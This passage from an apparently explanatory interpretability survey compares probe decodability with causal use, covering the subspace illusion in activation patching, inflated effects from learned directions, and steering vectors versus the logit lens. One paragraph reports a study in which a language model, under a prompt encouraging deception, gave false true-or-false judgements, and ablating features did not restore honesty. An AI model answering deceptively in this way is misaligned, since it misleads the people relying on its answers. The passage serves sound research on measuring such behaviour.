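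Only 46 of the 1,330 cells passed every test, partly because they had to meet several strict thresholds at once. Of all 1,330 cells, about 32% met the strictest standard for shape, 19% were owned and 42% were causally active. If these three properties were independent, about 33 cells would have passed every test. Owned shapes were causally active about as often as inherited ones (41% and 42%), so ownership does little to predict whether the model uses a shape.

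### Decodable but unused

The difference between encoding a structure and using it is more directly visible in small models. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied two-layer networks trained on nested brackets. Probes could read the nesting depth. Ablating the directions the probes used had almost no effect, but performance collapsed when the researchers blocked a single attention link to the most recent unclosed bracket.

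Probes can decode information that the model doesn't use, and they can also miss information that it does use. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that probes could read the count from the final layer's object tokens, the vectors for image patches that contain objects, but patching these tokens no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count.

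Language models also show a gap between what a probe can decode and what affects the model's answers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) asked a model to judge 800 statements as true or false under a prompt that encouraged deception. Ablating 16 sparse-autoencoder entries that ranked highly for both a probe and the output's gradient changed 90 answers, 86 of them from true to false. This did not make the model more honest, since accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Ablating entries that ranked highly only for the probe shifted the probe's reading more but changed far fewer answers.

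*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports an even sharper split in Llama-3.2-1B. Ablating features linked only to the probe changed none of the model's top predictions, while ablating features linked only to the output changed all of them. But the researchers chose these features by tracing influence on the probe and the output, so the result partly confirms that the tracing works. The sets of features linked only to the output were also about twice as large on average.

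### The subspace illusion

A patch can succeed even if the model does not normally use the patched direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The third unit carries x to the output. The first varies with x but is disconnected from the output. The second can affect the output but is dormant, because it is always zero.

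Suppose a researcher patches from an input x′ along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden units become

((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x),

and the output is 2(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′. The patch works perfectly without touching the unit that carries the signal. Variation in the disconnected unit has activated the dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on sentences about Mary and John like those used to test NDM. They trained a direction inside the eighth feed-forward layer so that patching it would change which name the model predicts. The patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, the reduction was 13.5%. Patching the entire layer slightly increased the preference for the correct name.

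A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. Patching along it reduced the preference by 140.7%, where anything above 100% reverses the preference. The reduction was still 127.5% after removing the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads could not read, and patching the whole vector gave a reduction of 123.6%. Feed-forward layers are more prone to the illusion because they have many disconnected directions, which do not affect the layer's output. In GPT-2 Small, such a layer has 3,072 hidden units but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected.

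Comparing against random subspaces of the same dimension does not detect this problem, because those subspaces are unlikely to combine the right disconnected and dormant directions. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their control.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret such cases. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the hidden layer's coordinates in the copying network can make the illusory direction play the role of the faithful one. Wu and colleagues argued in a reply that these effects can still be meaningful.

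### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explained when patching one direction can change the output more than patching the whole activation vector. Let Δ be the difference between the two activation vectors and q the gradient of the output score. For small changes, the effects are

whole vector: q·Δ

unit direction d: (q·d)(d·Δ).

The effects along any full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole vector. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole vector only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign. The largest possible effect is ½(q·Δ + |q||Δ|), for the direction halfway between q and Δ. This effect can be large even when q and Δ are perpendicular, so that the whole vector has no effect.

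In the triangle-and-heptagon example, suppose that a later layer reads only the triangle plane and answers "yes" if u₁·x exceeds ¼. Replacing Monday's activation vector with Thursday's, while keeping the same triangle feature, does not change the answer, because the two vectors differ by v₄ − v₁, which is perpendicular to u₁. This difference has length 1.95, so patching along the direction halfway between u₁ and v₄ − v₁ raises u₁·x by ½ × 1.95 = 0.97. If the second triangle feature is active, u₁·x rises from −0.50 to 0.47 and the answer changes to "yes". An analyst who tried only this patch would wrongly conclude that the answer depends on the day.

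Training can select such directions. Distributed alignment search, the method that Makelov and colleagues used, adjusts a direction until patching it produces the desired answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz applied it to the last activation vector before the output, where patching the whole vector has exactly the same effect as changing the input. With the usual training objective, patching the learned direction typically had 1.6 to 3 times that effect, depending on the model. When they trained the direction to match the whole-vector effect, the result was typically within 3% of it.

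In six small models, patching the learned direction had a larger effect than patching the whole vector at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, patching the direction had an effect even though patching the whole vector, alone or with one other part of the same layer, had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the input. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of every learned direction next to the effect of the whole vector at the same location.

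Their comparison measures the size of an effect but does not identify the right direction. The illusory direction in the copying network would pass, because it has exactly the same effect as the whole vector. Kumar and colleagues' subspaces are less likely to show inflated effects because they are computed from centroids, without training on the output. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's tests, the difference between two class averages usually had about the same effect as the whole vector.

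### Steering without decodability

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour. Lee and colleagues distinguish the claim that a probe can measure a concept from the claim that a steering vector can change it. The main proofs linking the two claims apply only to a model's last layer.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) compared steering and decoding for 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, in six language models. The steering vectors were the average activation on prompts with worked examples minus the average on prompts without them. For decoding, Nadaf used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to intermediate activations. A method counted as successful if it was right more than 10% of the time. Both methods succeeded in 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model, only steering in 10, only decoding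 in 3, and neither in 1.

For capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, steering gave the right answer 88% of the time, but the lens ranked the right answer among its top ten tokens in at most 5.6% of cases at any layer. A likely explanation is that the vector specifies which task to perform and later layers then work out the answer. Steering worked best in early layers, and projecting the vectors through the output layer mostly gave unrelated tokens.

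Differences in scoring may also explain part of the gap. Steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in a short generated text (up to five tokens for capitals), while the lens had to predict the answer's first token immediately. Even when Nadaf applied the lens to steered activations, it scored at most 7.8% on capitals.

A non-linear probe recovered the answer in five of the ten steering-only cases, including capitals in Llama. Three of the other five cases involved the colours of objects, and the probe's top ten guesses included the right colour more than 80% of the time. But a control probe trained on shuffled labels did at least as well, because a few common colours cover most answers, so the test can't show whether those activations contain the colour. In the last two cases, first letters in Llama and synonyms in Mistral, the probe barely outperformed its control.
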